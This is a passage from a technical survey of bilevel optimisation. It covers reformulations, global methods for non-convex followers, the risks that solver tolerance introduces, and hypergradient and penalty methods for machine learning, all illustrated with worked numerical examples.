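The two multipliers, μ₁ and μ₂, always add up to 1. If x is positive, only the first constraint binds, so μ₁ = 1 and μ₂ = 0. If x is negative, only the second binds, so μ₁ = 0 and μ₂ = 1. At x = 0 both constraints bind, and the multipliers can split the total of 1 in any way. The point x = 0, y = 1 with μ₁ = 0 and μ₂ = 1 is a local optimum of the reformulation, with value 1. At nearby feasible points μ₂ is still positive, so the second constraint must bind and x cannot be positive, and making x negative raises the leader's cost. In the original game, however, the leader could lower its cost by increasing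 x slightly.

This cannot happen if the follower's multipliers are unique. Relaxation can also help. If the solver requires only that μ₂(1 + x − y) be at most t, it can gradually lower μ₂ while increasing x, and get close to x = 0.5 without ever increasing the objective.

### Sensitivities and gap functions

Two recent lines of work avoid solving the KKT reformulation directly. One, *A Sensitivity-Based Method for Bilevel Optimization Problems* (Nolasco, King and Vassiliadis, 2025), keeps the two levels separate. For each x, the method solves the follower's problem and identifies the constraints that bind. It then differentiates the KKT conditions to find how y changes with x, and uses the chain rule to get the slope of φ. In the first example, y moves one for one with x when x is between 0 and 1, and stays constant when x is above 1.

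The method assumes that the follower's problem is strictly convex, that the binding constraints have linearly independent gradients, and that no binding constraint has a zero multiplier. If the follower's problem is linear, the method adds a tiny quadratic term to the follower's objective. Under these and some further technical assumptions, the method's limit points correspond to S-stationary points of the KKT reformulation. Nolasco and colleagues tested it on 13 problems from BOLIB, a public library of bilevel test problems, with only one to three variables per player. It matched the best known value on all 13, taking 0.2 to 5.4 seconds on each.

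They also had to start from several points and keep the best result. In one of the 13, a classic problem from chemical engineering, the leader minimises (x − 3)² + (y − 2)². The follower wants y as close to 5 as possible, subject to three linear constraints. φ has local minima of 5 at x = 1, 9 at x = 3 and 9.8 at x = 4.4. A single descent may end at any of these. The assumptions fail at x = 2 and x = 4, the kinks between the minima, where a constraint starts or stops binding.

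Bai, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Limiting Stationarity of Regularized Gap-Function Reformulations for Bilevel Optimization with Unbounded Multipliers*, study a reformulation that replaces the follower's problem with a single constraint, which requires a gap function to be zero. The function is built from the follower's cost plus each multiplier times its constraint function, the expression behind the lower limit in strong duality. At an optimal response, y minimises this expression and the multipliers maximise it. The gap function measures how much changing y could still lower the expression and changing the multipliers could still raise it, less a quadratic penalty on the size of these changes. For a convex follower it is never negative, and it is zero exactly when y is a best response and the multipliers match it. In the first example, with x = 2, y = 1 and penalties of half the squared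 distance, the gap is 0 if β = 2 and 1/6 if β = 1.

The gap function is smooth, and its gradient needs only first derivatives of the follower's functions, whereas a solver working on the balance condition needs second derivatives, which matters in large problems. But requiring the gap to be zero also violates the standard constraint qualifications, so methods add the gap to the leader's cost with a weight that grows without limit. Bai and colleagues prove that the limit is still C-stationary under qualifications on the original constraints and on the KKT reformulation, and they construct a case in which it is not M-stationary. They then give a method with two penalty weights that reaches M-stationary points. In the example where the leader's cost is (x − 2)² + 3y, M-stationarity excludes the peak at x = 1. It does not exclude x = 1 in the original example, where the cost is (x − 2)² + y²,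 because φ is flat just to the left of that point and falls to the right.

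## Can the problem be solved globally when the follower's problem is non-convex?

The problem can be solved globally, but only when it is small and only up to a tolerance. The algorithms that guarantee a global optimum have to solve several non-convex problems globally at every step. The tolerance matters more than in ordinary optimisation. In one example with eight follower variables, an error of 10⁻⁸ in the follower's constraints leads the leader to an arbitrarily bad decision.

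### The optimal-value reformulation

Whereas the KKT conditions compare y only with nearby responses, the optimal-value reformulation compares it with the follower's best response anywhere. It keeps x and y as variables, and the leader's problem becomes:

minimise F(x, y) subject to G(x, y) ≤ 0, g(x, y) ≤ 0 and f(x, y) ≤ v(x).

No feasible y has a cost below v(x), so the last constraint holds only if y is globally optimal for the follower. The reformulation is therefore exact for the optimistic version, whether or not f and g are convex. Outrata introduced it in 1990. It has no multipliers, and Nolasco and colleagues note that its local and global optima are the same as the game's, which is not always true of the KKT reformulation.

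*Constraint qualifications and optimality conditions in bilevel optimization* (2019) credits James Mirrlees with pointing out that, when the follower's problem is non-convex, an optimal solution of the game may not even be a stationary point of the KKT reformulation. This happens in the earlier example with two valleys, where the follower minimises (y² − 1)² − xy, the leader minimises (x − 0.5)² + (y + 1)², and the optimum is x = 0 and y = −1. The follower's KKT condition is x = 4y³ − 4y. Increasing y slightly from −1 along this curve raises x by about eight times as much, which moves x towards 0.5 and lowers the leader's cost. A solver working on the KKT conditions would therefore move away from the optimum.

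The optimal-value reformulation is hard to use because of the function v, which rarely has a formula. Computing v at a single x means solving a non-convex problem globally. The function also has kinks where the follower switches from one local minimum to another. In the example, v(x) is about −|x| − x²/16 near zero, so its slope jumps from 1 to −1 at x = 0. Since f(x, y) is never below v(x), the constraint f(x, y) ≤ v(x) can only hold with equality. *A novel approach for bilevel programs based on Wolfe duality* (2023) points out that a standard constraint qualification therefore fails at every feasible point, and that ordinary optimisation algorithms cannot be applied directly.

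### Replacing v with known responses

Alexander Mitsos, Panayiotis Lemonidis and Paul Barton found a way to use the reformulation without a formula for v. Let ŷ be any response that the follower could choose. Its cost f(x, ŷ) is at least v(x), so every solution of the game satisfies

f(x, y) ≤ f(x, ŷ).

This inequality is called a cut. Its right-hand side is an ordinary function of x, because ŷ is a fixed list of numbers. The algorithm collects cuts one at a time:

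1. Minimise F over x and y subject to both players' constraints and the cuts so far. The result is a lower bound on the leader's optimal cost. Call the solution (x̄, ȳ).
2. Fix x̄ and solve the follower's problem globally. This gives a best response ŷ and the value v(x̄).
3. Keep x̄ fixed and minimise F over all responses that cost the follower at most v(x̄) + ε. The result is an upper bound.
4. Stop if the lowest upper bound and the latest lower bound are close enough. Otherwise add the cut for ŷ and return to step 1.

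The upper bound requires a separate step because the ȳ from step 1 is usually not a response the follower would choose. Without any cuts, step 1 lets the leader make both decisions.

The table shows the algorithm on the two-valley example, with x between −1 and 1, y between −2 and 2, and a tolerance ε of 10⁻⁵.

| Round | x̄ | ȳ | Lower bound | Best response ŷ | Upper bound from step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
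| 1 | 0.5 | −1 | 0 | 1.057 | 4.23 |
| 2 | 0.0068 | −0.999 | 0.243 | 1.001 | 4.24 |
| 3 | 0.0000014 | −1.000 | 0.249999 | 1.000 | 0.249999 |

The follower minimizes an objective that equals 0.014 − 1.057x at the first best response, y = 1.057, and x at y = −1. The cut therefore allows y = −1 only if x is at most 0.014/2.057, or about 0.0068. The next cut lowers this limit to about 0.0000014, and the lower bound rises almost to the true optimum of 0.25.

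The upper bound stays above 4 for two rounds, since the follower prefers the right valley at every positive x. It drops in the third round only because of the tolerance ε. At x = 0.0000014 the follower's objective is about 0.000003 higher in the left valley than in the right one. This difference is within ε, so step 3 accepts y = −1.

The algorithm always stops after finitely many rounds. If f(x̄, ȳ) exceeds v(x̄) + ε, the new cut excludes (x̄, ȳ) and, because f is continuous, every point within some fixed distance of it. A bounded region can contain only finitely many points at least that far apart. Once f(x̄, ȳ) is within ε of the follower's optimal value v(x̄), step 3 accepts ȳ and the two bounds meet.

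*Global Solution of Bilevel Programs with Nonconvex Functions*, by Mitsos, Lemonidis and Barton, assumes that all functions are continuous, all variables are bounded, and any equality constraints on the follower do not involve x. It also assumes a regularity condition on the follower's problem, which matters when the follower's constraints depend on x. In that case, a cut is valid only where ŷ is feasible, so the lower-bounding problem must use binary variables to switch each cut on and off. The regularity condition ensures that each cut applies to a whole neighbourhood of x̄. Later versions of the method by Mitsos and others allow integer variables and follower equality constraints that depend on x.

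The KKT conditions can still tighten the lower bound. Mitsos (2006), in *Man-Portable Power Generation Devices*, a doctoral thesis mostly about small fuel cells, adds them to step 1 when the follower's problem satisfies a constraint qualification, because every global optimum of the follower then satisfies them. In the example, this raises the first lower bound only from 0 to about 0.005.

### Branch-and-Sandwich

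The lower-bounding problem grows with every cut. Polyxeni-Margarita Kleniati and Claire Adjiman avoided this in *Branch-and-Sandwich* (2012), which splits the ranges of x and y into smaller and smaller boxes. For each box, the algorithm computes lower and upper bounds on both the leader's optimal cost and the follower's optimal value, using problems that stay the same size throughout.

Discarding boxes takes more care than in an ordinary branching method. In the example, suppose the algorithm is examining leader decisions x between 0 and 0.1 and has split the follower's range at y = 0. Where y ≥ 0, the leader's cost is at least 1, so this half cannot contain the leader's optimum. But if the algorithm discarded it completely, it would take y ≈ −0.99 as the follower's best response to x = 0.1 and compute a leader's cost of 0.16, less than the true optimum of 0.25. Branch-and-Sandwich therefore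 moves such boxes to a separate list, where it no longer searches them for solutions but still uses them to bound the follower's optimal value.

The algorithm deletes a box completely only if the follower would never respond there. When x is between 0.1 and 1, the follower's objective value is at least 0.099 for any response in the left half and at most −0.1 at y = 1, so the algorithm can delete the left half completely.

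Kleniati and Adjiman proved that the algorithm reaches a solution within a given tolerance in finitely many steps, and used it to solve 34 problems from the literature. Paulavičius, Kleniati and Adjiman (2017) implemented it in the open-source solver *BASBL*. BASBL needs known bounds on every variable, continuous functions, and a constraint qualification for the follower's problem at every x. Six of the ten kinds of subproblem it can use require a global solver such as BARON or ANTIGONE.

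The alternatives available at the time handled fewer kinds of problems. For example, the bilevel tool in the modelling system GAMS automatically replaces the follower's problem with its KKT conditions, so it is limited to convex follower problems.

BASBL came with a public test library, BASBLib, which records the best known solution of each problem and corrects errors in the literature. Earlier collections mostly covered linear, quadratic or convex followers. An exception was a set of 36 problems, each chosen because the follower was non-convex or because the problem's structure made algorithms fail. BASBLib also includes some problems with no leader variables because they exposed faults in earlier methods.

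Tanınmış, Gaar and colleagues (2026) write in *On solving integer bilevel optimization problems* that both general approaches need so much computation that they are limited to instances with very few variables and constraints. Solving larger problems requires some special structure in the follower's problem.

### Polynomial problems

If all the functions are polynomials, one can approximate v from below by a polynomial p. For fixed p, one way to prove that f(x, y) − p(x) is never negative is to write it as a sum of squares. One can search for such a proof by solving a semidefinite program, which is a linear program with the extra condition that a matrix built from its variables has no negative eigenvalues. Solvers can find the global optimum of a semidefinite program efficiently. Once p has replaced v, semidefinite programs of increasing size also give lower bounds on the optimal value of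 the leader's problem.

Because p lies below v, the constraint f(x, y) ≤ p(x) may exclude every response, so the method allows some slack ε. In the example with two valleys, the quadratic −0.29 − 0.93x² lies below v for x between −1 and 1, with a gap of 0.29 at x = 0. If ε were less than 0.29, the follower would have no allowed response at x = 0, where the optimum lies. Polynomials of higher degree approximate v more closely, but the gap shrinks only slowly near a kink.

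*Convergent Semidefinite Programming Relaxations for Global Bilevel Polynomial Optimization Problems* (2015) proves that such a scheme converges to a global solution of the problem with slack. In an example where the follower's problem is non-convex and each player has one variable, the solver returned x = −1.0000 and y = 0.9996, while the true solution is x = −1 and y = 1. The leader's value was −0.0004 instead of 0, slightly better than the true optimum.

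If the follower's constraints depend on x, the proof also needs v to be continuous, but v can be discontinuous even in very simple problems. For example, if the follower minimises −y subject to 0 ≤ y ≤ 1 and xy ≤ 0, it chooses y = 1 when x ≤ 0 and y = 0 when x > 0, so v jumps from −1 to 0.

The size of the matrices limits how large a problem can be solved. For N variables in total and polynomials of degree 2d, the main matrix has (N+d choose d) rows, so ten variables give 66 rows at degree 4 and 1,001 at degree 8.

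### Followers with few variables

Mitsos and colleagues build their cuts from follower responses found as the algorithm runs. If the follower has only one or two variables, one can instead lay a grid over all its options in advance and replace v(x) with the follower's lowest objective value on the grid. *A Discretization Approach for Bilevel Optimization with Low-Dimensional and Non-Convex Lower-Level* (Jiang, Tsaknakis and colleagues, 2025) does this for followers whose options form a bounded convex set that does not depend on x.

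The minimum of several functions still has kinks, and Jiang and colleagues smooth them. They give each of the k grid points a weight pᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1, and minimise the weighted average of the objective values at those points plus (λ/2)Σpᵢ². Without the last term, all the weight would go to the point with the lowest value. The term makes the best weights unique and the approximate value function differentiable, so a gradient method can be applied to the leader's problem.

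The approximation differs from v by at most 2LD√m/k^(1/m) + λ/2, where m is the number of follower variables, k is the number of grid points, D bounds the size of y, and L bounds the slope of f. The number of grid points needed for a given accuracy rises steeply with m. With L = D = 1, reducing the first term to 0.01 takes 200 points for one variable, 80,000 for two, and about 2 × 10¹³ for five.

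Jiang and colleagues suggest using the method to weight the predictions of machine-learning models, typically tens of them. Their error bound gives no useful guarantee for that many models. When the follower's constraints are complicated, they sample points at random, and they acknowledge that this does not provably cover the whole set.

A coarse grid can shift the value of x at which the follower seems to switch valleys. Suppose the grid for the example with two valleys contains y = −1 and y = 0.9 but nothing closer to 1. The follower's cost at y = 0.9 is 0.0361 − 0.9x, so y = −1 looks optimal until x reaches 0.019. The leader would choose x = 0.019 and expect a cost of 0.23, but the follower would respond with y ≈ 1, and the leader's actual cost would be 4.24.

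The guarantee is also weaker than for the methods above. The grid handles the follower's local optima, but the gradient method finds only a stationary point of the leader's approximate problem.

### Followers who choose whole numbers

Tanınmış and colleagues study games in which all variables are whole numbers, the leader's objective and all the constraints are linear, and the follower minimises a quadratic function q(y) that need not be convex. The leader's decision affects the follower's constraints but not the follower's objective.

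Their method starts by ignoring the follower's objective. Whenever the solver finds a pair (x, y) in which y is not a best response to x, it adds a linear inequality that excludes the pair and keeps every pair that could be the solution. The inequality comes from an improving direction Δ, a step from y to y + Δ that stays feasible and lowers q.

For example, let the follower minimise q(y) = 2y − y² over whole numbers from 0 to 3, subject to y ≤ x. Increasing y by 1 changes q by 1 − 2y, which is negative when y is at least 1. So a pair with y ≥ 1 and y + 1 ≤ x cannot be a solution, because the follower would do better by choosing y + 1. Every solution therefore has either y = 0 or y = x. For x = 3, this rules out y = 1 and y = 2.

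The change 1 − 2y is linear in y even though q is not, as is true for every quadratic function. Each condition that a solution must satisfy, such as "y = 0 or y = x", is therefore a choice between linear alternatives. One linear program can find an inequality that holds under all the alternatives and excludes the unwanted pair. *On SOCP-based disjunctive cuts* (Gaar, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier method that compares q(y) with the objective value of one fixed better response. The resulting condition is convex only if q is, so the method does not work for non-convex followers.

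Tanınmış and colleagues tested their method on 180 knapsack games. The leader sets only the knapsack's capacity, and the follower chooses from 25 or 50 items whose values depend on which others are chosen. With one processor core and a limit of 600 seconds per game, the method solved 109 games to proven optimality, and the average time, including unsolved games, was 279 seconds. An existing solver for linear games with whole-number variables, applied after replacing each product of variables with a new variable, solved 100 games and took 351 seconds on average.

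Which method solved more games depended on how many of the possible interactions between items were present. With 10% present, the existing solver solved 51 of 60 games and the new method solved 38. With all present, the new method solved 34 and the existing solver solved 22. About four in ten games remained unsolved after ten minutes, even with one leader variable and at most 50 yes-or-no choices for the follower.

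Tanınmış and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Bomze, Horländer and Schmidt on followers with continuous variables and non-convex quadratic objectives. The paper proves that the leader-follower problem is Σ₂ᵖ-hard in this case and gives a method that alternates between computing lower and upper bounds and stops after finitely many steps.

### When the tolerance changes the answer

All the continuous methods above allow slight violations of non-linear constraints, because global solvers for non-convex problems need this tolerance to stop after finitely many steps. *On a Computationally Ill-Behaved Bilevel Problem* (Beck, Bienstock and colleagues, 2022) constructs a game in which these small errors make the result badly wrong.

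Both players maximise in this game. The leader chooses x₁ and x₂, each from an interval that starts at 1 or above. In the version with n = 6, the follower chooses y₁ to y₈ and maximises

y₁ − y₆(x₁ + x₂ − y₇ − y₈).

The follower's constraints are:

- y₁ + y₆ = 1/2.
- yᵢ² ≤ yᵢ₊₁ for i from 1 to 5, and y₁ to y₆ are not negative.
- y₇ is between 0 and x₁, and y₈ is between −x₂ and x₂.

The leader maximises x₁ − 2y₇ + y₈.

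The chain of squares forces y₆ to be positive, because if y₆ were 0, all the earlier variables would be 0 too, which contradicts y₁ + y₆ = 1/2. Since y₆ is positive, the follower minimizes the bracket by choosing y₇ = x₁ and y₈ = x₂. The leader therefore gets x₂ − x₁ and should choose the smallest x₁ and the largest x₂.

But the lower bound on y₆ can be tiny. If y₁ is 1/2, the next four variables can be 1/4, 1/16, 1/256 and 1/65,536, and y₆ then has to be at least the square of the last, about 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. A solver with a tolerance of 10⁻⁸ accepts y₆ = 0. The bracket then has no effect on the follower's objective, so the follower appears indifferent between all values of y₇ and y₈. In the optimistic version, the solver picks y₇ = 0 and y₈ = x₂, so the leader seems to get x₁ + x₂ and chooses the largest x₁.

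Suppose x₁ can be between 1 and 100 and x₂ between 1 and 2. The solver returns x₁ = 100 and x₂ = 2 with a value of 102, but the follower's true response gives the leader −98. The correct decision is x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, with a value of 1. The error grows without bound as the interval for x₁ widens. The pessimistic version also goes wrong, because the follower appears to choose y₇ = x₁ and y₈ = −x₂, so the leader picks the smallest x₂.

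Nothing in the game looks suspicious. The follower has only 8 variables and 16 constraints, every constraint coefficient is 1, the best response is unique, and the follower's feasible set is convex and satisfies Slater's condition. The only non-convex terms are the products in the follower's objective. A smaller tolerance helps only for short chains, because each extra variable in the chain squares the threshold. With n = 7 the threshold is about 5 × 10⁻²⁰, beyond the precision of ordinary computer arithmetic.

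Small solver errors do less harm in linear games. Beck and colleagues prove that if a solver's answer violates the conditions of a linear game by at most ε, and the follower's multipliers are close to a corner of their feasible set, then an exactly feasible pair (x, y) exists nearby. The distance to this pair and the difference in the leader's objective are both at most a constant times ε. The constant depends on the data and can be written with a reasonable number of digits, but it may still be large.

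They left open whether games with convex followers are also safe. A variation on their example shows that convexity in y alone is not enough. Let the leader choose t between 1 and 10, and a number s that the same chain of squares, now among the leader's constraints, keeps at or above 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. The leader minimises 2y − t. The follower minimises −sy with y between 0 and t, which is a linear problem once the leader has moved. The follower's only best response is y = t, so the leader's objective equals t and it should choose t = 1. But if s is as small as possible, y = 0 is within 2.3 × 10⁻⁹ of the follower's optimal value. A solver with a tolerance of 10⁻⁸ can therefore return t = 10 and y = 0, with a leader's objective of −10, when the follower's true best response to t = 10 would make it 10. The variation relies on the product sy, so it does not settle the case where the follower's objective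 is convex in x and y together.

### Checking the leader's decision afterwards

Beck and colleagues recommend checking a computed solution. The basic check is to keep the solver's x, discard its y, solve the follower's problem globally at that x, and recompute F and any coupling constraints with the new response.

This check would have caught an error that several well-known sources repeat. In one linear textbook game, the leader minimises x − 4y and the follower minimises y, subject to four constraints. The published optimum is x = y = 4, with a value of −12. Paulavičius and colleagues point out that the follower would respond to x = 4 with y = 0, which gives the leader a value of 4. The true optimum is x = 2 and y = 1, with a value of −2.

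The basic check can fail when the follower is nearly indifferent between responses, because the solver that computes the response has a tolerance too. A safer version solves two more problems at the same x to find the leader's lowest and highest cost over all responses within the tolerance of the follower's optimum. A wide gap between the two costs means the leader's result depends on differences in the follower's objective that are too small for the solver to resolve.

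The example with two valleys shows why this matters even when an algorithm has worked as intended. The algorithm returned x = 0.0000014 with a cost of 0.25, but the follower's exact response to that x is y ≈ 1, which raises the leader's cost to 4.25. The two extra problems give 0.25 and 4.25. The leader can avoid the risk by choosing x = −0.01, where the left valley is clearly better for the follower and the leader's cost is 0.26.

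In the game of Beck and colleagues, the basic check at x₁ = 100 and x₂ = 2 may confirm the wrong value of 102. The two extra problems give 102 and −102, which shows that something is wrong but doesn't give the true value of −98. Finding it requires a much smaller tolerance or an argument by hand that y₆ cannot be zero.

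## How do gradient methods work when the follower has one well-behaved response?

Gradient methods compute the slope of φ, the leader's objective after the follower responds, and move the leader's decision x downhill until that slope is close to zero. If the follower's problem is strongly convex and has no constraints, its response y(x) is unique and changes smoothly with x, so φ has a slope everywhere. These methods can handle games with millions of variables, but they are guaranteed to find only a stationary point of φ, which may not be the Stackelberg equilibrium.

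### The hypergradient

The gradient of φ is called the hypergradient. With one variable per player, it is the chain-rule formula from earlier, φ′(x) = ∂F/∂x + y′(x) · ∂F/∂y. The hard part is computing y′(x), the rate at which the follower's response changes with x. We can do this with the implicit function theorem, without a formula for y(x).

At the follower's response, the slope of f in y is zero, and this is true for every x. When x increases slightly, that slope changes at the rate ∂²f/∂x∂y because x has moved, and at the rate y′(x) · ∂²f/∂y² because y has moved too. The two changes must cancel, so

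y′(x) = −(∂²f/∂x∂y) / (∂²f/∂y²).

Strong convexity keeps the denominator above a fixed positive number.

In Stackelberg's duopoly, the follower minimises f = y² − (12 − x)y, so ∂²f/∂x∂y = 1, ∂²f/∂y² = 2 and y′ = −1/2. The follower cuts its output by half a unit for every extra unit the leader makes. The leader's profit is (12 − x − y)x, and its direct gradient, with y held fixed, is 12 − 2x − y. Each unit the follower cuts adds x to the leader's profit, so the total gradient is 12 − 2x − y + x/2.

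At x = y = 4, the outcome when both firms move at once, the direct gradient is 0. The total gradient is +2, so a leader that can commit should produce more. At x = 6 and y = 3, the direct gradient is −3 and the follower's reaction contributes +3, so the total is 0. Moving x by half the total gradient at each step takes it from 4 to 5, then to 5.5 and 5.75, and it approaches 6.

### When the follower has a million variables

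If the follower chooses m numbers, the second derivative in y becomes the Hessian, a matrix with m rows and m columns. The hypergradient is then

∇φ = ∇ₓF − ∇²ₓᵧf (∇²ᵧᵧf)⁻¹ ∇ᵧF.

For m = 1,000,000 the Hessian has 10¹² entries, and inverting it takes on the order of 10¹⁸ operations. According to *Bilevel Learning*, a survey by Grazzi, Pontil and colleagues, researchers used this approach in the early 1990s, but it spread only when automatic differentiation, the software used to train neural networks, inspired approximations that need little computation.

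Implicit differentiation avoids computing the inverse by solving the linear system ∇²ᵧᵧf · w = ∇ᵧF for the vector w. The hypergradient is then ∇ₓF − ∇²ₓᵧf · w. In the duopoly at x = 4, the system is 2w = 4, so w = 2, which is the part the direct gradient misses.

The conjugate gradient method solves such a system using only products of the Hessian with vectors. Each product measures how fast the follower's gradient changes as y moves in one direction. Automatic differentiation computes it without forming the matrix, using about as much computation as a few gradients. The number of products needed depends on the condition number κ, roughly the ratio of the follower's largest curvature to its smallest. A bound used in *Accelerating Inexact HyperGradient Descent for Bilevel Optimization* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) implies that 84 products are enough to reduce the error by a factor of a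 million when κ = 100, however large m is.

Unrolling, or iterative differentiation, instead treats the follower's solution steps as one long formula and differentiates through all of them. If the duopoly follower starts at y = 0 and takes gradient steps of size 1/4, each step replaces y with y/2 + (12 − x)/4, and therefore y′ with y′/2 − 1/4. After three steps at x = 4, y is 3.5 and y′ is −0.4375, so the estimated gradient of the leader's profit is 2.25, while the exact gradient is 2. After ten steps the estimate is 2.002.

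Unrolling gives the exact gradient for a follower that stops after T steps, and it can also tune the follower's algorithm, for example its step size. But it has to store every intermediate y, so its memory use grows with T. Implicit differentiation stores only the last y, though any error in y or w carries over into the gradient. With both methods, the error shrinks geometrically with the number of steps. Most implementations start each solve from the previous answer, which is a good guess because y(x) changes smoothly.

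### Two follower problems instead of second derivatives

Penalty methods need only first derivatives. They start from the optimal-value reformulation, drop its constraint f(x, y) ≤ v(x), and add λ(f(x, y) − v(x)) to the leader's objective, with a large weight λ. For each x they solve two problems. One gives y*, the follower's true response, and the other gives ỹ, which minimises F + λf and so leans slightly towards the leader's interests. The estimated hypergradient is

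∇ₓF(x, ỹ) + λ(∇ₓf(x, ỹ) − ∇ₓf(x, y*)).

The last term is the gradient of v. Since y* minimises f, a small shift in y* has no first-order effect on v(x), so computing the gradient does not require the derivative of the response.

In the duopoly at x = 4, y* is 4 and ỹ is 4 − 2/λ. The estimated gradient of profit is 2 + 2/λ, which is 2.2 at λ = 10 and 2.02 at λ = 100. The method therefore stops slightly past the optimum, at x ≈ 6.32 for λ = 10 and x ≈ 6.03 for λ = 100.

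Chen, Ma and Zhang (2023), in *Near-Optimal Nonconvex-Strongly-Convex Bilevel Optimization with Fully First-Order Oracles*, use an error bound of order κ³/λ, so λ must grow like κ³/ε to reduce the error to ε. Earlier analyses took smaller leader steps as λ grew, but Chen, Ma and Zhang proved that this is unnecessary because the curvature of the penalised objective, once ỹ and y* are substituted, stays bounded. In the duopoly that curvature is 1 − 1/(2λ), which approaches 1 as λ grows.

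A symmetric finite difference makes the estimate more accurate without extra computation. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Faster Gradient Methods for Highly-Smooth Stochastic Bilevel Optimization*, observe that the penalty formula is a finite difference with step 1/λ. They replace it with a symmetric one by solving the follower's problem once with F/λ added to f and once with F/λ subtracted. The error then falls like 1/λ² if the functions are smooth enough. In the duopoly, the two responses at x = 4 are 4 − 2/λ and 4 + 2/λ, the errors cancel, and the estimate is exactly 2.

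### Tuning training settings

Researchers built most of these methods for machine learning, where the follower trains a model. The leader chooses settings x, such as how heavily to penalise large model weights. The follower chooses the weights y that minimise the training error plus the penalty, and the leader wants a low error on separate validation data.

Suppose the model has one weight y, the training error is ½(y − 3)², the penalty is (x/2)y², and the validation error is ½(y − 2)². The follower responds with y = 3/(1 + x). With no penalty (x = 0), y = 3 and the hypergradient is −3, so the leader should raise x. At x = 1/2, the response is y = 2 and the hypergradient is zero.

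People used to search for good settings by trying values on a grid. With ten values for each of ten settings, a grid requires 10¹⁰ training runs, whereas one hypergradient gives the slope for every setting at once.

Chen, Ma and Zhang first tested their penalty method on one such setting, for a linear regression with 4,177 samples and 8 features. They used λ = 1,000 and took ten solver steps on each follower problem per leader step. The exact response has a formula here, so they could check that x converged to a stationary point of φ and that the solutions to both follower problems converged to the true ones. They then tested the method on a text-classification task with about 100,000 features, each with its own penalty, where it beat the earlier methods they compared it with. According to Chen, Li and colleagues, penalty methods of this type are the only ones that scale to training a language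 model with 32 billion parameters.

The theory covers the text-classification task because logistic regression with a penalty on the weights is strongly convex. Neural networks fall outside the theory because their training problems have many optima. Grazzi and colleagues report that people still use the same algorithms for neural networks, with varying success. They also warn that settings with a low validation error can still do badly on new data.

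### How much computation a given accuracy takes

The standard guarantee assumes that the follower's objective is strongly convex in y, that the gradients of F and f and the second derivatives of f change at a bounded rate, and that the slope of F in y is bounded. The table gives the number of evaluations that the best methods need to make the hypergradient smaller than ε, ignoring κ, constants and logarithms. (Grazzi and colleagues apply the tolerance to the squared gradient, so their exponents are half as large.)

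| What the method can evaluate | Further assumption | Evaluations | Increase when ε is ten times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact gradients | None | ε⁻² | 100 times |
| Exact gradients | Second derivatives of F and third derivatives of f change at a bounded rate | ε^(−1.75) | 56 times |
| Noisy gradients and Hessian products | Noise in the Hessian averages out and has bounded variance | ε⁻⁴ | 10,000 times |
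| Noisy gradients | One more smooth derivative of the follower's gradient in y | ε⁻⁵ | 100,000 times |
| Noisy gradients | None | ε⁻⁶ | 1,000,000 times |

Machine learning methods usually estimate each gradient from a small sample of the data, so the gradients are noisy. Penalty methods amplify this noise because the formula multiplies a small difference by λ. *A Single-Loop, Constant-Batch First-Order Penalty Method for Stochastic Bilevel Optimization* (2026) identifies this amplification as the main difficulty with a large λ.

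The duopoly shows where the exponent 6 comes from. Suppose every evaluation of ∂f/∂x has a random error of about 0.1. The difference between two evaluations then has an error of about 0.14, which multiplying by λ raises to 1.4 at λ = 10 and 14 at λ = 100. To reduce this to the size of the penalty error, 0.2 at λ = 10 and 0.02 at λ = 100, a method must average about 50 and 500,000 evaluations, respectively. Ten times the accuracy requires 10,000 times as many evaluations per leader step and 100 times as many steps, or a million times as many evaluations in total.

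Under the basic assumptions, no method that relies on noisy gradients alone can do better than about ε⁻⁶ evaluations, as Gu, Wu and Yang (2026) prove in *An Ω(κᵧ⁸ε⁻⁶) Lower Bound for Stochastic NC-SC Bilevel Optimization with First-order Oracles*. They construct a game in which a method has to discover on the order of ε⁻² hidden coordinates one after another. Each evaluation reveals the next coordinate with a probability of only order ε⁴, so the search takes about ε⁻⁶ evaluations. The optimal dependence on κ is open. Even with exact gradients, the best method in their comparison needs work of order κ^3.5, while the best lower bound is of order κ^2.5.

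If the follower's gradient has p smooth derivatives in y, the exponent falls to 4 + 2/p. Pan and Yang (2026) prove in *Optimal Stochastic Bilevel Optimization with First-Order Oracles* that this is optimal for every fixed p. Their method estimates the Hessian products needed for implicit differentiation from gradients at points a distance τ apart. A smaller τ reduces the systematic error but magnifies the noise, just as a larger λ does. The method updates x, y and w once each per round, so it never solves the follower's problem fully.

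These lower bounds assume fresh noise in every evaluation. In machine learning, a method can often evaluate the same data sample at two nearby points, and much of the noise then cancels. Chen, Li and colleagues cite methods that use this to reach ε⁻³, but these methods also require the gradients and Hessians of the individual samples to change smoothly on average.

### A stationary point is not an equilibrium

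All these rates are for reaching a point where the hypergradient is small, which may not be an equilibrium. In an example by Grazzi and colleagues, the leader minimises y and the follower minimises (y − (x³ − x))², so φ(x) = x³ − x. If x must lie between −2 and 2, descent from x = 1 ends near x = 0.58, where φ is about −0.38. The equilibrium is at x = −2, where φ is −6. A method that starts at the local maximum, x ≈ −0.58, does not move because the gradient there is zero.

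Chen, Ma and Zhang deal with the second problem by adding a small random push whenever the gradient is small. Under the extra smoothness assumption in the table, their method needs about the same number of evaluations to reach a point where φ hardly curves downwards in any direction. It can therefore escape maxima and most saddle points, but not poor local minima. Finding the global minimum of a general non-convex function can take exponentially many evaluations, so methods of this kind are not designed to find it.

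### Followers with constraints

Constraints put kinks in the follower's response. Suppose the duopoly follower can make at most 3.2 units. It produces 3.2 when x is below 5.6 and (12 − x)/2 when x is above 5.6. The slope of the leader's profit is 8.8 − 2x below the kink and 6 − x above it. The profit has a peak of 19.36 at x = 4.4 and a lower peak of 18 at x = 6. A gradient method that starts at x = 5.7 climbs to the lower peak.

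If a contract instead obliges the follower to make at least 3.2 units, the two pieces swap places. The profit is now highest at the kink, x = 5.6, where its slope drops from +0.4 to −2.4. The slope isn't zero at any x, so a method with a fixed step size can keep jumping back and forth across the kink.

One can still compute the hypergradient away from the kinks by differentiating the KKT conditions, as Nolasco and colleagues do. But each step then requires finding the binding constraints and inverting a second matrix as well as the Hessian. Grazzi and colleagues suggest that this is why almost all methods built for machine learning avoid follower constraints. *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (2026) lists the exceptions. Several allow only linear constraints, and others allow convex constraints but need a strongly convex objective.

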